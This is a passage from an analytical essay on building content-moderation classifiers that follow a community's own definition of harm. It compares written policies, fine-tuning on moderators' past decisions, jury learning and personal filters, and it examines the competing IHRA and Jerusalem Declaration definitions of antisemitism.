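The labels are also open to question. Members of the research team did all the labelling, and none was an expert moderator. On the random set, two of them initially disagreed about 31 posts, more than they eventually labelled harmful. They settled 21 by discussion and left ten to a third colleague. Their agreement across the benchmark was good by the usual measure (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But an F1 of 0.60 measures agreement with these researchers' reading of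 Bluesky's policy, and Bluesky's moderators or users might read it differently.

### Safety classifiers against general-purpose models

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two specialised classifiers. One of them, Llama Guard 4, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta made it, scored 0.44. The researchers conclude that training a classifier on a fixed list of categories makes it hard to steer with a new policy. That is probably part of the explanation, but Meta also shrank the model, which may have lowered its score too.

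Shieldstral did no better, although its developers designed it to follow new policies. It caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the random set, for an F1 of 0.13. A general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35, but it appears to have had 24 billion parameters, eight times as many as Shieldstral. The set-up may also have increased false alarms. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as harmful if any answer passed the threshold. They also put the whole policy in a part of the prompt that Shieldstral's developers had meant for a short task description.

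These results suggest that a safety classifier is not necessarily the best tool for applying a community's policy. They may not hold for all policy-following classifiers, because ModerationBench did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or the original CoPE, which accept only text. For now, the evidence favours a capable general-purpose model over a specialised one for communities that want to try this approach on posts with images.

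### Can a community put its definition into words?

Even a model that followed every policy perfectly would be of little use to a community that could not write down its definition of harm. Much of what members know is tacit, meaning they can use it to judge a case but cannot state it as a rule. For example, a forum regular can often tell a friendly insult from a hostile one without being able to explain how.

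Careful policies still leave some of this knowledge out. Willner and Chakrabarti offer a sample hate speech policy that lists twelve protected characteristics and builds its other definitions on them. It defines a derogatory slur as a name for a protected group with "an inherent negative connotation", and it excludes reclaimed slurs. But it doesn't list the reclaimed words or explain who may use them. The model has to infer both from its training data, which probably reflect the general public's use of a word better than one community's.

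The obvious remedy is to add detail to the policy. Willner and Chakrabarti warned in 2024 that language models lack an intuitive grasp of human norms, so a policy has to spell out what a human moderator would take for granted. They admitted that such policies can be onerous to write and so repetitive that people struggle to read them. Newer models can work with less detail. Gemini did well on ModerationBench with guidelines that Bluesky had written for its users. Still, a community may have to choose between a short policy that its members can debate and a long one that leaves less for the model to interpret.

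CoPE avoids part of the problem by using policies that do not depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. It argues that the need for clear policies is valuable in itself, because people have to state their criteria instead of assuming that everyone shares them. This is a good argument for a platform with thousands of reviewers, but it is less convincing for a forum like r/wallstreetbets, where "autistic" can be a joke among members and the speaker's intention decides whether it is an insult.

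Some of these failures come from missing context rather than tacit knowledge. The forum could easily write a rule that members may use the word about themselves, but a classifier that receives only the text of a post cannot determine whether its author is a member. It would need information about the author or the conversation, and more labels would not supply that. ModerationBench has the same limit, since both the models and the human labellers received each post without the surrounding thread. CoPE's low score on harassment may have a similar cause.

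ModerationBench also offers evidence that written definitions alone do not settle hard cases. After labelling 100 posts as a trial, the researchers had to add rules to Bluesky's published definitions on matters such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. Even with these rules, most of their disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky leaves those labels to human moderators and does not publish their detailed rules.

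The models had trouble with the same kinds of cases. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed when they had the same policy. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions, such as the one for crude language that attacks no one. Two researchers judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, and they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. Both models could quote the policy to support their decisions, so the text of the policy can't settle these cases on its own.

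However, people can state much of the knowledge that seems tacit, even if they haven't yet done so. The disability representatives Thieme and colleagues interviewed could explain good representation once they had photographs to discuss. The rule against blindfolds fits in one sentence, although few sighted people would have thought to write it. Binocular labeling and the researchers' trial on Bluesky posts both rely on examples in the same way, since people find a case the policy does not settle and then add a rule for it.

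The format of a policy can also help. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, report that discussions at IBM easily produced policies too abstract to enforce. Their format for AI systems' policies requires policy writers to list what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. Their software can also generate training or test examples from the finished policy, so a written definition need not stay in the prompt.

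A written policy can replace a large training set, but a community would still need some expert labels to check whether its text works. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a deployed system that labels content according to a written policy. Before the platform relies on the system's figures for a policy, the system must perform well enough on a test set that policy experts have labelled. The platform repeats the check later in case the policy, the content or the model has changed.

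The examples in ModerationBench may contain little that the written policy leaves out, because Bluesky wrote the policy first and the examples were decisions made under it. The tie between rules and examples on that benchmark therefore doesn't prove that words can capture everything that cases can. A fairer test would use a community whose standards developed without a written policy. The zero-shot tests by Xu and colleagues come closer, because disability organisations helped to write the guidelines, but those guidelines still contain only what the organisations and researchers managed to put into words.

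## The case for training on the community's own labels

Labels may capture tacit knowledge that a written guideline leaves out, because each moderation decision shows what the moderator considered harmful or acceptable. If a model can learn the pattern from enough decisions, the community doesn't have to put it into words. The model can also need little compute to run, because a small model trained for one forum doesn't need a long policy in its prompt or the abilities of a large general-purpose model.

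Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, looked for unwritten moderation criteria in 97 Reddit forums. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each forum's record of removed and surviving comments. It predicted removals with an average F1 of 0.81, while ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the forum's name and 0.68 when given its official rules. About half the comments were removals, so flagging everything would have scored 0.67. The rules helped in some forums, such as r/fantasyfootball, where they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, though BERT reached 0.82. In r/Games, moderators often removed comments that criticised game companies, which would be hard to predict from a general rule about civility or low-quality comments.

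The comparison is a little unfair to written rules because moderators don't enforce every rule. When ChatGPT was given the rules, it had to judge whether they prohibited a comment, rather than predict whether moderators would delete it, as it did when given only the forum's name.

### From labelled cases to a classifier

A community starts by collecting items to label. A forum can use comments that its moderators removed and a sample of those they left up, while a group without moderation records has to find examples itself. The collection should include close calls, because a model trained only on blatant abuse and friendly chat learns little about the boundary between them. Members or experts then label the items. If two people label some of the same items, the community can measure how often they disagree, which is a rough guide to how well a classifier could do.

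The team first sets aside some labelled items, often 20%, for testing. Comments from the same conversation should all go on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy. The team then fine-tunes a model with LoRA. For each training item, the model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, such as "True" and "False", and training adjusts the parameters LoRA added to make the labelled answer more probable.

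The classifier's score is the probability of "True", and the team has to choose a threshold for it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on held-out items to meet a target. One of their measures is recall at 90% precision. To find it, a team lowers the threshold as far as it can while at least nine in ten flagged items are real violations, then checks what share of all violations the classifier catches. The team should measure the final result on fresh items.

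Thresholds are harder to set for models that reason in writing before they answer, because their scores cluster near 0 and 1. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model produces a score. Liu and colleagues spread the scores out by averaging over several rounds of reasoning, and the benefit levelled off after about four rounds.

The last step is to read the errors with people from the community. Some will be the classifier's mistakes and others will be in the labels, and outsiders often can't tell which are which.

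### SLM-Mod

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for 15 popular Reddit forums, including r/AskHistorians, r/nba and the debating forum r/changemyview. They sampled 10,000 comments per forum from 2016 and early 2017, about half of which moderators had removed. For each forum, they fine-tuned three small models, all under 15 billion parameters, on 80% of the comments and tested them on the rest. The prompt contained the comment, the one before it and the forum's rules. They gave the same prompt to three larger models without fine-tuning them.

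| Model | Fine-tuned | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | Yes | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.725 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.658 | 0.763 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.433 |
| Command R+ | No | 0.605 | 0.855 | 0.228 |

These are averages over the 15 forums, and guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. In every forum, the best small model was more accurate than any large one. The advantage was mostly in recall, since GPT-4o missed more than half of the comments moderators had removed. Results also varied widely between forums. The fine-tuned Mistral model's accuracy was 0.92 in r/changemyview but only 0.65 in r/AskReddit.

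Low recall might only mean that the large models had a high threshold for flagging comments, and a lower one could have closed much of the gap. Zhan and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen removed comment scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one, which is meant to measure performance across all thresholds. On samples from two forums, with 5% removed comments, the average AUC was 0.785 for Mistral and 0.687 for GPT-4o. But these figures are almost the same as the models' average accuracy in those forums (0.783 and 0.684), as they would be if the researchers had calculated AUC from yes-or-no answers, so they may not measure performance at other thresholds. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they used ChatGPT's probabilities. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.90 for BERT.

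Every model's precision would also be lower on real traffic. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular forums are antisocial. At that rate, and with their average error rates, the Mistral models would flag about 39 bad comments and 208 acceptable ones in every 1,000, a precision of 0.16. GPT-4o would flag about 22 bad comments and 124 acceptable ones, with similar precision but little more than half the Mistral models' recall. These figures are consistent with the researchers' suggestion to use small models to pick out comments for human review. The researchers also suggest large models for automatic removal, but even Command R+, the most precise, would be wrong in more than half of its removals.

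The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because the forums' rules were probably several years newer than the decisions, since the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit for a 2024 study. The fine-tuned models had the same rules but could learn the older standard from the labels. Kim and colleagues also used decisions from 2016 and 2017, so their test with rules may have the same flaw.

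Adding two or four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped Command R+, whose accuracy in r/changemyview rose from 0.68 to 0.75 with two examples. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, examples made little difference or made results worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in the same forum fell from 0.79 to 0.72 with four examples. But this is a weak test of in-context examples, because the researchers picked them at random, and on Bluesky the choice of examples mattered a lot.

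Regardless of these scores, a small model with downloadable weights lets a forum decide when its standard changes, because the forum can run the model itself. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the new version misclassified 10.7% of the comments that the old one had classified correctly.

### Borrowing another forum's classifier

Zhan and colleagues also tested each forum's models on the other 14 forums. A Mistral model trained on r/politics had an accuracy of 0.75 in r/IAmA, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.73. In r/askscience, the best models trained on other forums reached 0.65, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Using another forum's model could help a new forum with no moderation record, but the researchers knew which models were best only because they had the test results. On average, models trained on other forums had an accuracy of 0.64 in r/IAmA and 0.58 in r/askscience.

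A new forum can't rely on borrowing from the forum most like it, either. The researchers ran 135 statistical tests of whether similar size, descriptions or rules predicted a good match. Four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance.

On r/AskReddit, models trained on the forum's own moderation decisions did worse than models from at least seven other forums. This is some evidence that a community's own labels don't always capture its definition of harm. The moderators' decisions may have been inconsistent, or may have depended on things that a comment's text doesn't show.

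*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combined the votes of seven forums' classifiers to judge comments from 30 other forums. The best combination had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven forums' data and 0.52 for GPT-4o. If half the comments were removals, as in the training data, flagging every comment would score 0.67, so using other forums' classifiers would be only slightly better than using none. *MoMoE* also compares fine-tuned models with GPT-4o on the original seven forums, but this is not a replication of SLM-Mod, because the scores are the same as those calculated from SLM-Mod's precision and recall figures.

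### Tests with newer models

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test with newer models, but it covers what forum members like, which is at best indirect evidence of what they consider harmful. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums to test whether models could tell the most upvoted 5% from ordinary ones. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fine-tuned with LoRA had an AUC of 0.71 when its prompt included the forum's description and the preceding comment. With the same information but no fine-tuning, GPT-4o had 0.62 and GPT-5-mini 0.55. The comments date from the same months of 2016 and 2017 as SLM-Mod's.

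Comparing a model trained on one forum's labels with a model trained on labels pooled from all the forums is a fairer test of whether training captures anything particular to a community than comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, since labels from any Reddit forum might improve on prompting. In *VASTU*, the best classifier's AUC was 0.74 with each forum's own data and 0.73 with pooled data, so nearly everything it learned was common to all the forums. The difference was larger for moderators' removals. Kim and colleagues found that BERT's AUC rose from 0.80 with pooled data to 0.90 with each forum's own, which is probably the best evidence that moderators' decisions contain local patterns a model can learn.

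Stronger models might now infer more of a community's definition of harm from its rules. Gemini 3.5 did well on Bluesky posts with only the written policy, but the labels in that test followed the same policy. Predicting what volunteer moderators do seems harder. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini and a Gemini Flash model, the rules of 24 Reddit forums. On cases that human moderators had settled without dispute, the best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.61, averaged over "approve" and "remove". Random guesses would score about 0.50. The models had no access to the surrounding conversation, which may explain some of their errors.

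A forum can also use its past decisions without training a model on them. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that accept plain-language instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of text. They usually added the five most similar past cases to the prompt for each new item. This generally made Jev better at identifying which rule a comment broke, even when it already had all the written rules, but often only changed how readily Laya flagged content. Adding similar cases had caused comparable problems on Bluesky.

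### How few labels are enough?

SLM-Mod used about 8,000 labels per forum, more than most communities could produce. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) argued that even small forums could build classifiers for their own changing policies with far fewer. They used prompt-tuning, which trains a short series of numerical vectors to put in front of each prompt and leaves the model unchanged. One of their datasets mixes safe remarks with offensive ones that people wrote to fool an earlier classifier. On this dataset, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM had an F1 of 0.77 after training on 80 examples, compared with 0.67 for a BERT model trained on 24,000.

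Model size made a large difference. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 after 80 examples and 0.91 after 2,000. So in 2023, a community with a small dataset probably needed a large model.

Newer small models need less labeled data. Google's *Agile Classifiers*, a guide for developers, fine-tunes a Gemma model with LoRA on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset. The classifier had an F1 of 0.80 after 200 examples and 0.84 after 800, and its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. But ETHOS contains generic hate speech, and Gemma had probably learned common ideas about that in its original training, so the 200 examples may have done little more than indicate which familiar task to perform. The result is good evidence of data efficiency, but it doesn't show that 200 examples can teach a model an unfamiliar definition.

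Mozes and colleagues came closer to that with their own dataset. Three annotators labelled 150 answers to controversial questions for qualities such as neutrality, and PaLM reached an AUC of 0.96 on neutrality after 80 examples. But neutrality is a familiar idea. Xu and colleagues' 90 images for the blind guideline are a harder test because general ideas of harm don't cover blindfolds.

Reinforcement learning may further reduce the number of labels needed. The model writes several answers to each item, and training rewards those whose verdict matches the label. Some versions also reward sound reasoning. On three of Meta's moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On one task, 61 examples worked as well as 677, with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.87. The researchers had asked a model about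 each item six times and kept the 61 on which its answers differed. A community could run this check first and label only the items on which the answers differ. However, Meta's prompts also included the written policy, so the labels refined a definition the model had already been given.

### What the labels cost

Liu and colleagues write that policy makers at Meta first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. The labels often need several rounds of correction, each of which adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes months and raises the cost at least tenfold. Liu and colleagues present these figures as general experience, without supporting data, but the figures come from a company with far more money than any forum.

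A community may need less time to train its labellers, since its members already know the standard. But they have to look at the harmful material, and much of it may be about people like them. Xu and colleagues had researchers label the disability images partly to avoid exposing community members to such material.

Training on past moderation decisions means people don't have to review the same content again to label it, but volunteers made those decisions without pay. Alipour and colleagues cite research on burnout among volunteer moderators and an estimate that Reddit's volunteers do work worth at least $3.4 million a year.

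Small groups may never collect enough labels. A forum whose moderators remove 5% of comments needs about 80,000 comments to yield the 4,000 removals in a typical SLM-Mod training set. At 100 comments a day, collecting them would take more than two years.

### What past decisions teach a model

Moderators' decisions also contain many errors. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million actions in the public logs of 24 Reddit forums, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions. When a human overruled a bot, it was nearly always to restore a comment the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Humans also corrected each other, and the moderator who reversed a decision had served, on average, 51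 days longer than the one who made it.

Some labels have nothing to do with the comment they are attached to. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review. SLM-Mod's dataset probably has the same problem, since its labels are based only on whether moderators removed a comment within 24 hours of posting. A forum with full logs can leave out thread-wide removals and use only the final decision on each comment.

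Zhan and colleagues found errors of the opposite kind in r/changemyview. The forum's users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and a rule prohibits misuse of the award. The fine-tuned models flagged several comments that moderators had left up, such as one containing only a delta symbol. Moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, so the researchers concluded that the moderators had missed these.

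Random mistakes like these mostly lower a classifier's scores. A consistent bias is worse, because the classifier learns it and then scores well on test labels that have the same bias. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. They tested classifiers for 60 forums, and 16 of them flagged all 50 comments. The classifiers had learned a real pattern, since in 16% of forums moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that used the word. But moderators have an interest in suppressing complaints about themselves, and other members might not consider such comments harmful.

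The way researchers build their datasets can exaggerate these patterns. Removals make up about half of Kim and colleagues' data but only about 5% of ordinary comments. If moderators removed 90% of the comments mentioning "mod" in the balanced data, the equivalent figure in ordinary traffic would be about a third. A classifier that flagged every mention there would be wrong about two times in three.

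Surface cues account for much of what these models learn. Kim and colleagues built a second classifier that can score short phrases. Averaging its scores for the three-word fragments in each comment was enough for an AUC of 0.83, not far below BERT's 0.90. In r/politics, the word "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1 because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. The same cue could count against a comment about Russian novels, and it will cause errors more often as the forum's arguments change, unless the forum retrains its model.

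A model's written explanations won't reliably expose such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues found that training can produce plausible reasons made to fit the label, with little basis in the policy. Phrase scores are more useful because moderators can review the highest-scoring phrases, decide which reflect a standard they want to keep, and correct the labels behind the rest. They may also be able to write down some of the standards after all. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this process. A language model derives rules from similar past cases and is then fine-tuned a second time to use them.

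## The case for preserving disagreement within a community

When members of a community disagree about how to label an item, developers tend to settle it by majority vote. A classifier trained on the community's labels usually learns only that one label. Suppose 55 of a forum's 100 members accept a reclaimed slur in jokes and 45 do not. The majority label is "harmless", so a classifier that allows every such joke gets a perfect score while contradicting 45 members. Community definitions were meant to stop generic policies from overriding minority groups. People who want to preserve disagreement argue that majority labels repeat this error on a smaller scale by overriding the minority within the group. A written guideline has the same flaw if it contains only what most members accept.

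*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that shows how much disagreement a majority label can conceal. In that work, a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly accounted for labels from people outside the majority.

One remedy is a classifier that predicts the split, for example that 40% of members would call a post harmful. But the percentage doesn't show which members object. If the post is about transgender people and most of the objectors are transgender, a moderator may want to give their view more weight than a simple vote count would.

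### Choosing a jury

Jury learning predicts how each individual labeller would judge a new item. The training data must include each labeller's separate labels and some facts about them, such as gender or politics. The model learns from the text of the comment, the labeller's identity and the labeller's groups, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like. Whoever runs the classifier then chooses the make-up of the jury, which usually has 12 members. The software draws 100 juries with that make-up, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

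In an invented example, a member of a forum for disabled people greets the others as "fellow cripples" and complains about a broken lift. Harm scores run from 0 to 4, and an average of 1 or more counts as harmful. The model predicts that each younger member would give the post 0.4 and each older member would give it 1.9.

| Jury | Younger members | Older members | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
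| A | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | Acceptable |
| B | 4 | 8 | 1.40 | Harmful |

Jury A's average is (8 × 0.4 + 4 × 1.9) / 12 = 0.90. Replacing one of its younger members with an older one would raise the average to 1.03 and reverse the verdict. The software can search for the smallest such change, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, to show the operator how much a verdict depends on who was chosen. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by reserving four seats for women when a post is about women's rights.

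Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280. Two people who labelled the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual labellers' scores by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 when the model received information about the labellers' groups, and to 0.61 when it also received each labeller's identity. Individual differences therefore mattered more than group membership, which supports the view that a group doesn't have a single definition of harm. However, these groups were broad, such as women or conservatives, and members of one forum may have more in common.

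The researchers also asked moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and labellers had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest. Some of the differences probably came from the change of model, and the researchers didn't isolate that effect by comparing these juries with ones that matched the original pool. The test also doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

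A small community would struggle to supply the data. Each person in the study labelled at least 20 comments, and even this large pool of labellers could not fill every jury seat the moderators asked for. Jurors may also have to disclose private facts such as their sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that these could leak. In a forum with a few hundred members, a handful of such facts might identify someone.

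### A filter for each person

Personal classifiers let each member set their own definition of harm, so the community doesn't have to combine its members' views. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested whether users could personalize a classifier by putting a few examples or a definition in the prompt. It used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to classify toxic comments, spam and negative film reviews.

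Given enough examples of spam and negative reviews, but none of toxic comments, the model still blocked more than 98% of toxic comments. However, toxicity is a familiar category, so this result is weak evidence that the model could learn an unusual preference.

Unblocking a category is closer to what a dissenting member needs. The researchers simulated a user who accepts toxic comments by adding a few to the prompt with the label "benign". One or two were enough when the prompt contained little else, but they worked less well as the prompt gained more examples of the other harms. With eight of them and a definition that called toxicity benign, the model passed about 99% of toxic comments, even when the prompt contained 128 other examples. A personal exception can therefore still work in a prompt full of general rules if the user states it clearly and gives several examples.

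These simulated users accepted or rejected whole categories, whereas a real person might accept an insult from a friend and not from a stranger. Ordinary posts are also harder to classify. Without any personal settings, the model's F1 for harmful content fell from 0.89 on the standard datasets to 0.80 on 3,000 posts from Mastodon.

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) studied real users' preferences in *Promptimizer*. Their tool asks a person to describe a filter and label 20 comments for which the model's classification is uncertain, then drafts a more detailed description. The person can pick a mistake to fix, explain it, and choose among several proposed revisions. In a laboratory test, 16 social media users each labelled 200 comments and revised their filters three times. The filters reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.60, about the same as fully automatic revision (0.73 and 0.60).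 Every participant preferred having control over the changes.

The filters still missed four in ten of the comments that their makers wanted them to catch. This is partly because people's preferences are unsettled, so even one person can disagree with themselves about what to filter. One participant changed some labels while revising the filter, and a YouTube creator who later used the tool realised while labelling that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences".

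Ten YouTube creators used the tool for three weeks and made 41 filters, at a cost of $20 to $30 per person per week. Some filters were very specific, such as one for speculation about the creator's love life, but several creators separately built filters for spam and hate speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who face similar harms could share and adapt each other's filters. A shared filter that many people adopt would be close to a community definition, except that each person could edit their own copy.

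### How often moderators disagree

Moderators who enforce the same forum's rules also disagree. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the actions in the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, and in 87% of disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last.

How often people disagreed with each other is less clear. One of the study's counts found that 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases with only human moderators, and another found that 8% of disputed sequences began and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile, and together they put disputes between people at about 1% to 7% of the total. Even 7% could be too low as an estimate of disagreement in the community, because the logs record a dispute only when a second moderator acts on the same comment, and they leave out the views of ordinary members.

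Disputes were concentrated in cases where intent is hard to read. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one forum descend on another) were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed about spam or formatting.

Language models' best F1 for predicting the final decision was 0.52 on cases that divided human moderators, little better than guessing, compared with 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. But the "correct" answer in a disputed case was the last moderator's decision, so a low score may mean that there was no settled standard to predict. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones, and doubt that better models alone will solve the problem.

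### Two definitions of antisemitism

Sometimes the dispute is about the definition itself. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted a working definition of antisemitism in 2016. The definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and adds eleven examples. According to IHRA's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, more than 30 governments and international organisations have endorsed the definition.

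In 2021, a group of scholars published *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* as a rival to the IHRA definition, which they considered unclear in key respects. Bogle's review article, *Contemporary discourses on general definitions of antisemitism*, sets out the differences between the two. The declaration defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Five of its 15 guidelines describe speech and political action about Israel and Palestine that are not antisemitic in themselves.

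The two texts give the same answer on many posts and different answers on some posts about Israel, as these invented examples show.

| Post | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| "Jews secretly control the media." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour. Replace it with one state where everyone has equal rights." | Matches an example of antisemitism | Not antisemitic in itself |
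| "Boycott Israel, even if other countries behave worse." | May match the example about double standards | Not antisemitic in itself |

The second post repeats a claim that the IHRA text gives as an example of denying Jewish people self-determination. The declaration's guidelines allow people to oppose Zionism, criticise Israel's founding principles and support a single state with full equality. A labeller using either text still has to judge whether a post qualifies, because the declaration protects "evidence-based" criticism and the IHRA text exempts criticism similar to that made of any other country.

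Researchers have mostly built their classifiers around the IHRA definition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) used it to test eight open-weight models on 11,315 tweets that people had labelled under the same definition. Adding the core definition alone to the prompt left most models' scores unchanged or slightly lower, while adding its examples too improved most of them. The highest F1 was 0.66, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a prompt that guided it through several reasoning steps. Asked to define antisemitism, five of the eight models referred to the IHRA definition unprompted. A group that prefers the Jerusalem Declaration may therefore have to overcome a model's default as well as supply its own text.

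In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) chose the IHRA definition partly because they considered the Jerusalem Declaration hard to apply at scale. They argued that the declaration depends on context and the speaker's intent, which a post's text often doesn't reveal. Ullrich disagrees in *Defending the JDA*, calling the declaration an effective tool for classifying what is and isn't antisemitic.

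Wiedemann and Wehrend's choice of the IHRA definition probably affected what they found. They divided the definition into 26 categories, and their best model had an F1 of 0.83 at separating antisemitic posts from others. They then classified 125,718 German posts from the months around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. On Facebook, the posts they counted as antisemitic were most often about an alleged genocide in Gaza. The Jerusalem Declaration treats evidence-based criticism of Israel's conduct in Gaza as legitimate, so if they had used a classifier that followed it, they might have counted fewer of these posts as antisemitic and found a smaller rise in antisemitism.

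Even when using the same text, an expert and a second coder disagreed on about 14% of the posts they both labelled, and they reached at least moderate agreement in only 16 of the 26 categories. Some of the other categories had very few examples, which makes their agreement figures less reliable.

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, avoided the dispute by keeping only reports of incidents that both definitions count as antisemitic and dropping those labelled solely as anti-Israel. This tests the common ground more cleanly but leaves out the contested cases. Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on expert labels from an IHRA-based scheme and reached an F1 above 0.7, after leaving out comments that were antisemitic only in context. None of these four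 studies ran the same model under both definitions, so they don't show whether a classifier would change its answer on the second and third posts in the table.

### Who may set or change the definition

The two texts draw little of their authority from a mandate by the people they are meant to protect, since Jewish people at large did not vote on either one. According to New Politics' *Understanding Antisemitism Is About More Than Israel and Palestine*, Kenneth Stern, a lawyer at the American Jewish Committee, drafted the IHRA text to help data collectors decide which incidents to count. Governments later gave it political weight. The Jerusalem Declaration gets its authority from the expertise of its signatories, about 350 scholars in fields such as Holocaust history and Jewish studies.

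There is also no obvious body that could choose between the competing definitions. *Zur Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA)* (Kinzel and Poensgen, 2024) is a critical analysis of the declaration, published for RIAS, a German association of centres that monitor antisemitism. *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* (Dayan, 2026) reviews four competing definitions. A platform that adopts "the Jewish community's definition" therefore takes a side, even if unintentionally, in an argument among Jews.

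Involving members in building the classifier helps, but it doesn't settle who speaks for the community. Steffen and colleagues describe a classifier that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, is developing with experts and volunteers from the targeted community. Volunteers bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they have no more right than other members to speak for everyone. Jury learning raises the same question about the choice of jurors. An operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, and a platform could blame an unpopular removal on the jury. Gordon and colleagues recommend that operators publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

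The objections of people whose speech a definition restricts also deserve weight, even when those people don't belong to the group it protects. A group has a strong claim to say which depictions demean its members, but a rule on antisemitism may also limit what Palestinians can say about their own lives. In smaller communities, such as a forum, the moderators usually write the rules, and complaints about moderators were a common theme in the disputed cases on Reddit. A community can at least say in advance who may amend its definition and how members can appeal. Otherwise dissenters may have little choice but to write a rival definition, as scholars did with the Jerusalem Declaration.

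### Shared spaces need one decision

The main objection to preserving disagreement is that a moderator has to act. A comment in a shared thread is either visible to everyone or not, and a prediction that 58% of members object doesn't determine which it should be. Someone has to choose a threshold, and in doing so overrides the members who disagree with the result. Gordon and colleagues accept this, which is why their software ends with a single verdict.

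Personal filters avoid the need for a shared decision about a post, but they leave it in place for everyone else. They are therefore little use against representational harm or a false rumour, which neighbours and employers can still read. They also make the people under attack do the work of moderation, and sometimes pay for it.

Some filters that seem personal control a shared space. The YouTube creators could set theirs to delete comments or hold them for review, so one person's preferences could determine what a whole audience could read. The creators seem to have recognised this, since they wanted finer control over filters that affected their public channels than over those that only sorted comments for their own use.

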